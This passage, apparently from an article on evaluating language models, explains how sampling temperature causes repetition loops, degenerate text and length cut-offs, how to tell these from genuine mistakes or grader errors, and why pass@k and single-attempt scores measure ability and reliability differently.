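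A model can also loop by repeating a mistake. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same error several times. According to *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025), each repetition makes another more likely, and greedy decoding follows only one path, so the loop can continue until the output reaches the length limit.

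A response that loops until the limit usually contains no final answer, so a greedy test can suggest that a model can't solve a problem it would sometimes solve at a higher temperature. These measurements give some independent support to Google's advice to run Gemini 3 at T=1.0, although they come from much smaller models. Raising the temperature is only a partial fix. Pipis and colleagues found that at higher temperatures the OpenThinker student models rarely looped but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher model.

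Reasoning models can also do worse at high temperatures. La Rosa found that, with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 56% at T=0.7 to 46% at T=1.3, while its accuracy on the shorter GSM8K problems hardly changed. La Rosa used only 25 questions from each test, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Telling a mistake from a breakdown

In an accuracy score, a wrong calculation, an endless loop and a page of random words all count as the same failure. A tester can tell them apart by reading the saved responses and checking which ones reached the length limit.

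| What happened | How to recognise it | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The model made a mistake | The response is coherent and ends with a wrong answer | Compare it with other runs on the same question |
| The limit cut off a sensible answer | The text is coherent up to the limit | Raise the limit |
| The model looped | The same passage repeats many times | Rerun at a higher temperature |
| The text became random | A sensible opening turns into unrelated words | Rerun at a lower temperature or with truncation |
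| The grader missed the answer | The response contains a clear answer in an unexpected format | Fix the grading program |

A response that reaches the length limit has not necessarily broken down. La Rosa had Claude Fable 5.1 label 152 responses from four models without telling it which model or temperature had produced them. The sample included eight cut-off responses from Llama-3.1-8B at T=0.7, all coherent, and eight at T=1.3, all degenerate. Of the robust models' 21 cut-off responses at T=1.3, eight were degenerate, nine were coherent but unfinished, and four were complete or in the wrong format.

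Unreadable answers are also ambiguous. Of the 26 responses in which La Rosa's grading program found no answer, 15 contained a clear answer in an unexpected form, and only six were degenerate. On GSM8K, the program made the opposite error. When it found no answer in the expected form, it used the last number in the text, so it recorded random output as a wrong answer. These labels are uncertain, since Claude marked 34 of the 152 as borderline, but they show why a tester should read a sample of failures from each temperature.

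The change in the cut-off rate between temperatures is more informative than the rate at one temperature. OLMo-3 reached the limit on 47% of MMLU-Pro questions at T=0.7, 38% at T=1.0 and 68% at T=1.3, so the rate at T=0.7 alone could be mistaken for a breakdown. A safety tester can run the same check on refusal prompts before trusting a high-temperature result, because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

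### Ability and reliability

A score at one temperature can understate what a model can do, even when every response is coherent, and still give useful evidence about its reliability. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time at T=1.0 and another 10% of the time. Under the two-outcome formula, greedy decoding always gets the first right and the second wrong.

| Measure | Question with p=0.60 | Question with p=0.10 |
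|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% |
| One attempt at T=1.0 | 60% | 10% |
| At least one of five correct at T=1.0 | 99% | 41% |
| All five correct at T=1.0 | 7.8% | 0.001% |

On the first question, the model almost always finds the answer within five attempts at T=1.0, so its single-attempt score understates its ability. But it gets all five attempts right less than 8% of the time, and greedy decoding hides this unreliability. On the second question, greedy decoding hides the model's ability entirely.

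The right measure depends on how people will use the model. If each customer gets one response, the company needs the single-attempt score at the product's temperature. If a tester wants to know whether a model can help someone carry out a dangerous task, and that person can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer, pass@k is more relevant. A low single-attempt score is not reassuring in that case at any temperature.
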